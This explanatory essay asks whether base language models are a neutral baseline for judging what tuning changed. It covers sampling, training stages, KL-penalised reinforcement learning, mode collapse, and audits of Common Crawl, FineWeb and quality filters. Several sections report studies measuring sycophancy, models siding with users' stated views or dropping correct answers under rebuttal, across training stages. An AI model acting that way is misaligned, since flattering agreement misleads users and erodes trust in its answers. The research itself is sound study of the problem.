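# Whether base models are a valid neutral baseline for judging what tuning changed

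## What a base model is and why it is used as the baseline

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict very large amounts of text, which produces a *base model*. They then train the base model further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. This second phase is called *tuning* (many papers call it post-training or alignment), and the chatbots the public uses are tuned models.

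To find out what tuning does, such as whether it makes a model flatter its users or lean to one side in politics, researchers usually run the same test on the tuned model and the base model it came from, and attribute the difference to tuning. Many also treat the base model as a fair sample of what people write and how they behave, and so count any difference from it as distortion, but that assumption needs separate evidence.

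### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is called *sampling*. T is the *temperature*, which the user sets when running the model. At T = 1, the probabilities are the ones that training produced. If two tokens have probabilities of 75% and 25% at T = 1, they have 90% and 10% at T = 0.5, and about 63% and 37% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%. Researchers call always choosing that token *greedy decoding*.

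The decoding setting matters for any claim about human text. If three in four writers would answer yes to some question, a model that had learned this proportion perfectly would answer yes three times in four at T = 1, but always under greedy decoding. Some researchers avoid the problem by reading the model's probabilities instead of sampling.

### How developers make a model

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data and intermediate models from every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence of stages.

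*Pretraining* comes first and is by far the largest stage: up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from crawled sources. The model adjusts its internal numbers, or weights, θ, to maximise

J(θ) = Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁; θ),

as *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) writes the standard objective. For each token x in the corpus, the model does better the more probability it gave to that token in advance. Truth and politeness do not enter into it, except so far as they help to predict what comes next.

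*Midtraining* continues the same kind of prediction on a smaller, more selective mix of data. For Olmo 3, the mix was 100 billion tokens weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering, and the developers deliberately included some instruction data. They then trained the model to handle long documents on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on its size, which produced Olmo 3 Base.

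A base model has learned a great deal, but it is awkward to use. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that base models treat an instruction as text to complete. Given "Write a poem about rain", a base model may well add "of at least twelve lines, and hand it in on Friday", because the sentence could continue that way on a school worksheet.

*Supervised fine-tuning* deals with this by training the model on curated pairs of instructions and good responses. *Preference tuning* comes next, classically through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank alternative responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score well. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

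Many current training recipes end with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which suits tasks where a program can check the result. The model answers a question, the program scores the response against the correct answer, and training maximises the average score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, gives mathematics and code as typical uses.

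Tuning takes much less time than training the base model, which accounted for about 47 of the roughly 56 days it took to train the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Tuning methods also differ between model families. Tam (2026) points out in *The Neutral Mask* that the tuned version of Llama 3.1, a 2024 Meta model popular with researchers, had several rounds of supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation but no reinforcement learning. "The effect of tuning" therefore refers to a different set of methods in each family.

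### A starting point need not be neutral

The phrase "compared with the base model" can mean two things. The weaker claim is that the base model is a *starting-point baseline*, the "before" in a before-and-after comparison. This requires that the tuned model descends from that base model and that the test works on both. The stronger claim is that the base model is a *neutral baseline*, a stand-in for an unbiased distribution of human answers. This requires that people would have given the same answers in the same proportions.

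A base model can be a useful starting point for measuring what tuning changed without being neutral. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they would like to hear. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families of 3 to 8 billion parameters at each stage of training. In one test, a fictional user gives a short biography, states an opinion and asks the model which of two positions it supports. A model that sided with its users as often as against them would score 50%. The base models agreed with the user 71–72% of the time and the final tuned models 92–94%. Tuning added 20 to 22 percentage points, but the base models were already more than 20 points above an even split. About half of the tuned models' lean toward the user was therefore present before tuning, and treating the base score as neutral would miss it.

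An even split is a feature of the scale, though, and nobody had asked people these questions. Another test compares the models with a crowd of people. Both answer requests for personal advice, and a judge model decides whether each answer accepts the asker's framing of the problem. People accepted it in 63% of answers, and the base models in 80–86%. On a related set of posts, from askers whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, tuning lowered Olmo 3's rate from 90% to 74%, compared with 65% for people. This 16-point departure from the base model is an improvement when people are the baseline.

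These figures need care because many of the base models' answers were incoherent, and fewer than half remained after filtering. The base models were still not neutral after filtering, because the rate at which SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 base models accepted the framing rose above 90% among the coherent answers.

A base model's measured sycophancy also depends on the test. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every base model moved towards B. When the user objected only after the model had answered ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right"), the base models mostly kept their answers, and the tuned models changed theirs more often. Yang and colleagues found the reverse with harsher rebuttals, which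 named a wrong answer and sometimes cited an invented paper. The base models abandoned 59–78% of their correct answers and the final models 43–68%. The two set-ups also differ in prompt format and scoring, so the results do not flatly contradict each other, but a base rate cannot be stated without naming the test.

Even the modest claim is easy to get wrong. Yao and colleagues found that tuning multiplies the lead of a model's preferred answer over the runner-up by about two to twenty. A remark from the user can then shift the odds as far as before without changing the answer. Counting changed answers would therefore suggest that tuning had made the model harder to influence, when tuning had mainly widened the preferred answer's lead.

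### Where the neutral reading came from

The use of base models as a baseline comes partly from a view that spread among alignment researchers in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. On this view, a model that has learned only to predict text is a simulator, with no more aims of its own than the laws of physics have. The prompt sets up a situation and a speaker, and the model continues the text as similar text usually continues. The same model can produce a virtuous character or a dishonest one, and it would therefore be a mistake to attribute either character to the model itself.

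Tam's comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning fits this picture well. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The tuned model answered both with even-handed summaries. So the base model had no single partisan voice, but this does not show that its voices come in the proportions found among Americans or any other group of people. The simulator view does not imply that they do, and its early statement left open what would happen if the training data were a biased sample.

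Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) make the missing step explicit in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, probably the strongest current case for the neutral reading. They treat human dialogue as a mixture over speakers, each with their own beliefs, moods and goals. A base model learns this mixture without speaker labels and uses the context to narrow down who is talking. Their argument relies on two approximations. Given enough data and training, the model's distribution approaches that of the training corpus, and the corpus matches what people would really say, "assuming the corpus itself is representative". The second approximation depends on who writes on the internet and what developers keep, so a model could match its corpus perfectly and still be a poor guide to people.

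The other source is the habit of attributing a model's knowledge to pretraining and its behavior to tuning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a base model as "knowledge without behavior". If that were right, any behavior in a tuned model would have to come from tuning, and the base model would be neutral because it had no behavior of its own. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) observe in *Alignment Pretraining* that the field's focus on post-training methods assumes a "relatively neutral substrate", which they dispute with experiments on pretraining data. In sycophancy research, too, Yang and colleagues note that earlier work mostly blamed preference tuning and rarely checked the stages before it.

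### The case for using base models

The base model is still a defensible baseline because it shares the tuned model's architecture and pretraining, which no other comparison can offer. Another company's model differs in many ways, and a human survey measures people rather than a model. With a matched pair, researchers can hold almost everything fixed. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave both models byte-identical prompts so that only the weights differed.

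A base model and its tuned version can be very similar internally. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines where models store facts. The researchers ran each model on a false statement, copied in pieces of its internal state from a run on a matching true one, and recorded which pieces pushed its verdict from "false" towards "true". For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps for the base and tuned models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. The internal pattern linked to refusing harmful requests, however, differed between the two. Such similarity is useful in a baseline because changes are easier to see when most of the model's internals are recognisably the same.

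Another reason to use a base model as the baseline is that downloading one costs almost nothing, while pretraining a model for comparison is expensive. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models that Tice and colleagues pretrained to test their hypothesis took about 20,000 hours on a high-end H100 chip. But some models have no released base version. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a leading open model of its size, lacks one, and *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports the same for the larger models in the latest Qwen generations.

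The strongest argument for using the base model as the baseline is that no tuning objective has acted on it. No annotator ranked its answers, and no reward model scored them. If the concern is that raters' tastes or a company's policies have changed a model's behaviour, the base model is the last version from before those pressures began, even if its training data already included some instruction data.

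The base model is the right reference for measuring the total effect of tuning on a given test, but comparing it with the final model does not show how much each stage contributed. SmolLM3's rate on the harsh-rebuttal test fell from 66% in the base model to 24.5% after a stage of training on reasoning text, rose to 53% after supervised fine-tuning, and ended at 43% in the final model. Comparing only the first and last figures shows a moderate decline and misses the larger drop and partial recovery in between.

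A before-and-after comparison cannot show whether the base model is also neutral. That depends partly on how closely next-token training fits a corpus, what tuning does to that fit, whose writing the corpus contains, and how much of it machines wrote. It also depends on whether base models answer and behave as people do, and whether their text is as varied as human text. When tuning narrows a model's output, we need to know whether the output moves away from people or only away from the base model. We also need to know how much of the behaviour changes when experimenters change only the prompt, the reward or the pretraining data.

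## Theory: what next-word training fits and what tuning does to it

Next-token training moves a model towards the distribution of text in its corpus, and a short calculation shows why. Write p for the distribution of the corpus and q for the distribution of the model. The *log loss* is the average of −log q(x) over texts x drawn from the corpus. It is the training objective J(θ) with the sign reversed, so lower is better. Adding and subtracting log p(x) splits it into two parts:

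E_p[−log q(x)] = E_p[−log p(x)] + E_p[log p(x) − log q(x)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the *entropy* of the corpus, which measures how unpredictable the text is even to someone who knows its exact proportions. No model can reduce it. KL(p ‖ q) is the *KL divergence* from corpus to model, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Training can therefore lower the loss only by bringing the model's distribution closer to the corpus's.

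Suppose a question comes up repeatedly in the corpus, and three in four of the answers are yes and the rest are no. The entropy of the answers is 0.56 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A model that gives yes a probability of 75% has an average log loss equal to the entropy. The loss rises to 0.65 if the model gives yes a probability of 90%, and to 0.69 if it gives 50%. A model certain of yes would have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to no, which is the answer a quarter of the time.

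So the objective penalizes omissions much more than it penalizes excess spread. A model that cannot match its corpus exactly therefore tends to spread probability too widely, giving some to text that nobody would write. This may be one reason base models often ramble.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe supervised training as minimising the model's divergence from the empirical distribution, meaning the documents in the training set. A perfect score therefore shows only that the model matches those documents.

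### From people to text

People think or do something, some of them write about it, and developers collect some of that writing as training data for a model. Each step can change how common a thought or action is in the data.

Suppose 80 of 100 people hold view A and the other 20 hold view B. Each person who holds A writes one text on the subject, and each person who holds B writes ten. The corpus then contains 80 texts for A and 200 for B, so B makes up 200/280, or 71%, of the texts. A model that fits this corpus perfectly will express B in 71% of the texts it generates on the subject, although only 20% of the people hold that view.

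Collection can change the figure again. If a quality filter removes half of the B texts, B's share falls to 100/180, or 56%. If the crawler instead picks up every B text twice, the share rises to 83%. It is easiest to follow these changes as odds, because each step multiplies them:

odds of B in the corpus = odds of B among people × ratio of writing rates × ratio of collection rates

In the original example this is 0.25 × 10 × 1 = 2.5, which is the same as 71%.

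Better training does not correct the error, because the objective rewards predicting the text, and B is more common in the text than among people. On this corpus, the model that gives B a probability of 71% has a log loss of 0.60 nats. A model that gave B 20%, its share among people, would have a log loss of 1.21 nats, about twice as high.

The 20% also can't be recovered from the text alone. Twenty people who write ten pieces each leave the same 200 pieces as two hundred people who write one each. Telling the two cases apart takes outside information, such as author identities or a survey. Even that would not cover people who write things they do not believe, or behaviour that nobody writes about. The neutral reading holds only if the ratios are close to 1 or cancel out, and measuring them in real corpora requires audits of the data.

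### What the prompt contributes

The 71% is an average over the whole corpus, and a base model rarely gives it as an answer. The model predicts how a document like the one in the prompt would continue. If d stands for a kind of document,

P(answer | prompt) = Σ_d P(d | prompt) × P(answer | d, prompt)

Suppose B makes up 90% of the answers on a hobby forum and 30% of the answers in newspaper letters. If a prompt's wording makes a forum post 80% likely and a newspaper letter 20% likely, the model gives B a probability of 78%. If the wording makes a forum post 10% likely and a newspaper letter 90% likely, the same model, with the same weights, gives B a probability of 36%.

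A base model therefore has no single "unprompted" opinion that researchers could use as a baseline. Given an empty prompt, it starts an arbitrary document that is seldom about the question. A plain "Question: … Answer:" format is not neutral either, since it resembles exams, quizzes and help pages. Researchers can average over many prompts, but the average then depends on which prompts they choose. Even if a base model is a mixture of speakers, as Kang and colleagues hold, any measurement of the mixture depends on which speakers the question elicits.

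### What reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims at

Reinforcement learning replaces prediction with a reward r(y) for each response y. On its own, this objective does not reward variety. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and training explores every possible text. When the reward only marks answers as right or wrong, many policies tie for the highest score. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a model that always repeats one correct answer then scores the same as a model that gives all the correct answers in their original proportions.

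The usual remedy is to charge the model for moving away from where it started. Call the starting model q₀ and the tuned model q. Training then maximises

J(q) = E_q[r(y)] − β KL(q ‖ q₀)

where β is the price of departing from q₀. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

J(q) = E_q[r(y) − β log q(y) + β log q₀(y)] = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ q\*)

with

q\*(y) = q₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The term β log Z does not depend on q, and the remaining divergence is smallest, at zero, when q equals q\*. So the best tuned model gives each response its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β). Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, in which the starting model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. Where the evidence does not distinguish between two responses, the prior decides.

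Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

q\*(y₁)/q\*(y₂) = q₀(y₁)/q₀(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change, whatever the value of β. For example, if raters are indifferent between A and B, a base model with odds of 71 to 29 in favour of B has the same odds after tuning.

This can still look like an effect of tuning. Suppose a base model gives view B in 50% of its answers and view A in 20%, and is off the subject in the other 30%. The reward is 1 for any answer on the subject and 0 otherwise. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base model with the off-subject answers removed. B rises from 50% to 71%. A before-and-after comparison would show tuning moving the model 21 points towards B, although both views earned the same reward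 and the ratio of B to A stayed at 5 to 2.

### When the reward does take a side

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how far tuning shifts any behaviour under the same formula. If the base model shows the behaviour with probability p, the change is

p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's responses that show the behaviour, and m₀ is the average over those that do not. The direction of the change depends on the rewards. A tuned model becomes more sycophantic than its base model only if agreeing with a user's false belief earns more, on this exponential average, than correcting it. Shapira and colleagues trace such gaps to raters who prefer agreement, and found that reward models do score agreement higher on a nontrivial share of benchmark prompts.

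Their result counts against blaming everything on the base model, because optimisation pressure cannot make a behaviour more common unless the reward favours it. But the size of the change also depends on the base rate, p. If the reward triples the odds of a behaviour, a base rate of 1% becomes 3%, 50% becomes 75%, and 90% becomes 96%. The same reward thus produces a tuning effect of 2, 25 or 6 percentage points, depending only on the base model. This makes comparisons across model families hard to interpret unless researchers report odds as well as percentages.

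As β falls, the exponential average gives more weight to the highest rewards, so a few sycophantic responses with extremely high scores can reverse the direction of the change. A reward model that scores corrections higher on average could therefore still make a model more sycophantic under strong optimisation.

### When raters favour familiar text

Raters can also amplify a skew in the base model without caring about the subject at all. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, start from psychological evidence that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. They use the base model's own probability as a measure of how typical a response is, and write the reward as

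r(y) = r_true(y) + α log q₀(y)

where r_true is the real quality of the response and α is the strength of the raters' taste for typical text. (Their version includes a noise term, which cancels.) Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

q\*(y) ∝ q₀(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among responses of equal quality, tuning now raises the base probability to a power above 1, which favors the responses that were already more common. With a power of 3, a 60/40 split becomes 0.6³ to 0.4³, or 0.216 to 0.064, which is 77/23. This works like lowering the temperature to a third, except that it acts on whole responses instead of single tokens.

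In the earlier example, raising the odds of 2.5 to the same power gives 15.6. View B is held by 20% of the people but makes up 71% of the text, and tuning raises its share to 94% of the model's answers even if no rater agrees with it.

There is fairly good evidence that raters prefer responses that are more probable under a base model. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness scores from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The response with the higher base-model probability tended to get the higher helpfulness score, with an estimated α of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. In a looser test on four preference datasets and five base models, the preferred response was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, although some of those preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people.

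The data support the direction of the argument, but they do not establish a power of 3 or any other particular value. When two responses are equally correct, the more probable one may be clearer, in which case raters are rewarding a real difference in quality. The theory also uses the log probability of the whole response, while the estimates of α use the average per token. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.57, the formula as written gives a power of 6.7. If the reward really depends on the per-token average, the power for responses of 100 tokens is only about 1.06.

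### The single-peaked target

*Mode collapse* occurs when a tuned model concentrates its outputs on a few answers where many would do. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that even a perfectly trained model would often show it, because under commonly used settings the formula gives a target with a single peak. Researchers often attribute mode collapse to imperfect training instead.

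One cause is a small β. The formula divides the reward by β and exponentiates the result, so with β = 0.001 and two responses that started out equally likely, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better one e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times as likely. Reward models almost never give two responses exactly the same score, so a tiny and possibly meaningless difference can make one response almost certain to be chosen over the other.

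The other cause applies when all correct answers earn the same reward, as they usually do in mathematics. Equal rewards leave the relative odds of two correct answers unchanged at any β, so an answer that was much rarer than another in the base model remains so after tuning. Any peak among the correct answers therefore comes from the base model.

Between these extremes, β sets how much extra reward a response needs to make up for being less likely under the starting model. Two responses end up equally likely after tuning when the initially less likely one has a reward higher by β times the log of the starting odds. In the running example, with starting odds of 2.5 for view B and β = 0.1, view A would need a reward 0.09 higher than B's to become equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues use this condition to design a correction that raises the reward of good responses with low probability under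 the starting model.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the KL penalty as a guard against collapse. It proves that if the starting model gives every output some probability, the optimum does too, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. The proof is compatible with the argument of GX-Chen and colleagues, because an output with a probability of one in 10⁴³ still has some probability, even though a user would never see it.

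### Where training departs from the formula

All these results describe the best possible solution, and assume that the model can represent it and that training finds it. An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that these assumptions don't always hold. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. In theory, the odds between the two should have stayed at their starting values. With the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The base model's preference therefore predicted which answer tended to win, but the formula did not predict the collapse.

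One explanation, from Dymetman, is that a language model can easily learn to repeat a single correct answer, but keeping all the correct answers in their original proportions may require coordination between tokens that it cannot represent. With a small β, training then favors any gain in correctness, however much variety is lost. In Dymetman's example, a model that sees only the previous symbol generates sequences of three symbols, which are correct if the first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. At β = 0.1, the trained model put 97% of its probability on one of them, although the same type of model could have come much closer to the filtered distribution. This is a toy example, and Dymetman presents the extension to real models as a qualitative prediction.

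Many developers also leave out the penalty. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) notes that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 uses none, so β is zero and the optimum no longer depends on the starting model. The base model still influences the result, because training begins from its weights and can only reinforce responses that the model produces. The Olmo 3 variants that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept most of its diversity, while the full tuning pipelines lost most of it. Theory that covers only reinforcement learning therefore leaves out much of what tuning changes.

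The missing part includes supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes before reinforcement learning. It minimises log loss, so the decomposition at the start applies again, with the curated examples in place of the web corpus. Given enough training, the model moves towards the proportions in those examples, whatever the base model's proportions were. This can increase variety as well as reduce it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can be less or more diverse than the data they should match, and that fine-tuning can narrow the gap in both cases. Because fine-tuning usually comes first, q₀, the starting model in the formula for reinforcement learning, is often the fine-tuned model and not the base model. A skew that reinforcement learning preserves may therefore have come from the base model or from fine-tuning.

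### Tracing a skew back to its source

For two acceptable responses, the formulas above combine into a single line:

log tuned odds = γ × log starting odds + (difference in true reward)/β

If reinforcement learning starts from the base model and the formula holds, the line separates two effects that a raw before-and-after difference combines. A power γ above 1 amplifies the base model's existing preference, whichever answer it favours. A difference in reward pushes towards one particular answer, even if the base model was evenly split. Researchers could look for these effects by comparing base and tuned odds over many questions. Yao and colleagues found that tuning widens the lead of a model's preferred answer, which looks more like amplification, though supervised training on confident answers could produce the same pattern.

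A skew in a tuned model can therefore originate in the base model, and tuning can enlarge it even if no rater or developer favours that side. In the running example, a researcher who treats the base model as neutral would see view B rise from 71% to 94% and report a distortion of 23 points. The tuned model is 74 points too high when measured against the people, and 51 of those points were there before tuning.

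## Audits of pretraining data: whose writing it contains

How well a corpus represents people depends on who writes and on whose writing developers collect. Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit, does much of the collecting. It has archived web pages since 2008 and makes the archive available for free. By its own estimate, it supplies 70–90% of the training tokens for nearly all large language models, though Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also run their own crawlers. The open corpora FineWeb, DCLM and Nemotron-CC all draw on Common Crawl, so they share the gaps in its coverage.

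### What the crawl reaches

No crawler can fetch the whole web. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer about how they choose pages. Their software ranks domains by *harmonic centrality*, which is high when other domains can reach a domain through few links. The standard formula is

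H(v) = Σᵤ 1 / d(u, v)

where d(u, v) is the number of links on the shortest path from domain u to domain v. If 100 domains link directly to a site and another 1,000 reach it in two steps, the site scores 100 + 500 = 600. The crawler is more likely to visit high-scoring domains and takes more pages from them. It also gives priority to pages that it has not fetched recently, but about half of the addresses in a monthly crawl have still appeared in an earlier one.

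This ranking measures links, not writers, so a busy forum that few other sites link to can score below a company's home page. Common Crawl's staff reject the idea that the archive is a copy of the internet, and the director calls it an "academic sampling of the web". The June 2026 crawl contains 2.10 billion pages (Common Crawl, 2026), while Common Crawl's database already listed 25 billion addresses in August 2023.

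Common Crawl's archive lacks most writing from Facebook and other big social networks, which have long blocked its crawler. Common Crawl's executive director writes in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025) that the crawler does not log in to websites or go behind paywalls, and that it obeys robots.txt, a file in which site owners tell crawlers which pages not to visit. The archive therefore also contains little of what people write in closed groups, private messages or internal documents at work.

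It is less clear how much paywalled news the data contains. Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl* quotes the journalist Alex Reisner, who explains in The Atlantic that many news sites briefly show the full article before the browser runs the paywall code, and that some of these paywalls don't stop Common Crawl's software. Common Crawl's director also wrote in a mailing-list thread, *Questions on News Common Crawl data* (2025), that publishers often leave articles outside the paywall at first to attract crawlers. But the New York Times and a growing number of other publishers now block the crawler. An auditor therefore can't assume that paid journalism is absent, or that its share stays the same from year to year.

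English makes up roughly 41% of a recent crawl, according to Burns (2026) in *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit*, and W3Techs (2026) finds English on 49.7% of websites. The figures are not strictly comparable because the second counts whole sites, but they do not show that the crawl has a larger share of English than the web. Common Crawl (2024) nevertheless describes its data as biased towards English. Baack reports that one reason is that the crawler runs from the United States, so multilingual sites tend to show it their English version. Even a perfect sample of the web would not represent the world's population, most of whom do not speak English.

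Common Crawl also publishes the share of pages under each domain ending. In 2026, European country endings account for 29.7% of pages, Asian ones for 8.9% and African ones for 0.6%. These figures understate every region's share, because another 45% of pages are on .com or .net domains and could come from anywhere.

Each country's share of the crawl also changes for reasons that have little to do with how much its people write. Pages ending in .uk fell from 2.4% of the crawl in 2021 to 0.8% in 2023, then rose to 2.1% in 2024. The Brazilian and Australian shares also dipped in 2023 and recovered. People in all three countries are very unlikely to have stopped publishing for a year, so the dip probably came from how the pages were collected. Relative to its size, a corpus built only from the 2023 crawls would contain about a third as much .uk text as one built from the 2021 crawls.

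### Regions and topics in FineWeb

FineWeb is a cleaned version of Common Crawl's English pages, and FineWeb-2 extends the method to more than a thousand languages. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) audited all 30.9 billion documents in the two collections. They tried to infer each document's region from its web address, using country-code endings and a lookup table they had compiled from earlier crawls. They found enough evidence to assign a region to only 25.6% of documents.

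British English has the most labelled documents, 1.33 billion, while Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi, has 546. British English probably ranks above American English because British sites often use .uk, whereas American sites mostly use .com, which indicates no country. The labels are also rough, since even among those with the strongest evidence, only 41% matched the page's declared region.

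A single website supplied more than half of the documents in about a third of the language–region groups large enough to analyse. In 83 of these groups, every document came from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a site that mass-produces machine-translated pages. A model trained on such text may learn more about the site's publisher than about the country.

The audit also found that English text from different countries covers different subjects. Al Ghussin and colleagues sorted topics into 14 cultural categories and measured the distance between the countries' profiles. Indian and American English were 0.071 apart. When they split one region's documents in half at random, the halves were less than 0.002 apart in 95% of cases. The difference is therefore much larger than sampling noise, although the categories are uncertain. The automatic label matched the human label only 22%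 of the time on a test set where two annotators had agreed on a category.

An earlier version of the audit seemed to show that FineWeb had no usable evidence on Caribbean culture. The researchers had used a sample containing about one-fiftieth of the English text. In the full corpus, every combination of category and region had at least 50 documents, though the amounts varied more than a hundredfold. Audits that rely on samples, as many do, can easily mistake rare material for missing material.

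### What quality filters keep

Raw crawl data is full of menus, spam and duplicates, so developers have good reasons to filter it. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) cites a result in which a model trained on 38 billion filtered tokens performed comparably to one trained on 350 billion unfiltered tokens. The filter was FineWeb-Edu's, which scores documents for educational value. According to *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, the standard version of FineWeb-Edu keeps roughly 10% of FineWeb.

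When developers discard nine-tenths of the text, even a mild preference in the filter can change whose writing remains. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a document in Wikipedia's style can by itself raise its FineWeb-Edu score enough to get it into the corpus. Common Crawl reports that the rewriting reversed the filter's decision on about 7% of documents.

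In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined which writers a quality filter favors. They rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. This classifier learns to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from ordinary web pages, and scores new text higher the more it resembles the first group. The researchers applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers and matched the schools to census data. School newspapers suit this purpose because they are the same kind of publication, written by students who live in very different places.

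Articles from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. In a regression on 968 schools, those in entirely rural counties scored 6.9 percentage points below those in entirely urban ones, controlling for the other factors. Doubling local home values added 1 point. These effects are modest, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject mattered more, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than opinion pieces about food.

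The filter's scores had little to do with accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues ran it on about 17,600 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers had rated as reliable or unreliable, and found no significant difference in score between the two groups. The filter measured resemblance to its reference texts, which come from a narrow set of people, since Reddit's users in 2016 were 71% male and 59% were aged 18 to 29.

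In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the question to the wider web. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used software to extract the creators' interests, occupations and locations. They then ran ten common filters on a different page from each site.

One of these filters was a set of rules from Gopher, a DeepMind model, that removes pages for features such as short length, repetition or too many symbols. The rules removed 42% of pages by jewellery designers and 16% of pages by counsellors. This multiplies the odds of finding a counsellor's page rather than a jewellery designer's by 1.45 (84% kept against 58%). A second, independent filter with the same effect would bring the combined factor to about two. Sites about fashion and crafts tend to consist of pictures and product lists, with little ordinary prose, so they can fail the rules even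 though none of the rules mentions jewellery.

Other filters kept different kinds of pages, depending on their reference texts. When Lucy and colleagues simulated keeping only the top-scoring 10% of pages, a classifier based on pages linked from Reddit kept 43% of pages by game developers. The same classifier removed 31% of pages by home inspectors when only the bottom 10% of all pages were cut. Two filters based on Wikipedia produced topic rankings that agreed only weakly, because one was a classifier and the other measured how predictable the text was.

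Some expected biases did not appear. Nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organisations, even within the same topic, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can pay editors. A country's wealth was not significantly related to its scores, and an occupation's prestige was only weakly related to its scores. As in the school newspapers, subject and style appear to explain more than status does.

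Language filters have a clearer geographic effect. One widely used detector, set to remove pages that scored too low for English, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages contained Chinese paragraphs or translations, while others were in English but full of names that the detector did not recognise as English. Lucy and colleagues had already discarded pages that failed a first English check, so the real loss may be larger. They also tested each filter alone, while developers apply several in a row.

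### Safety filters

Developers also remove text that they consider harmful. This especially matters for before-and-after comparisons because tuning is often meant to reduce harmful output too. According to its technical report on Gemma 2, an open model family from 2024, Google filtered the pretraining data to reduce the risk of unwanted or unsafe outputs and to remove certain personal information. The report does not give the share of text removed. The developers of Apertus applied a toxicity filter to most of their web data, but exempted code, mathematics and two educational collections because they considered these already filtered.

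Developers may well have used a toxicity classifier to filter a base model's training text, even though no reward model has scored the model's answers. Suppose 4% of the replies on the raw web are abusive and a filter removes three-quarters of them. Abuse then makes up about 1% of the remaining replies. If the base model matches that rate and tuning lowers it to 0.1%, comparing the two models shows a drop of 0.9 points, although filtering and tuning together account for a drop of 3.9 points.

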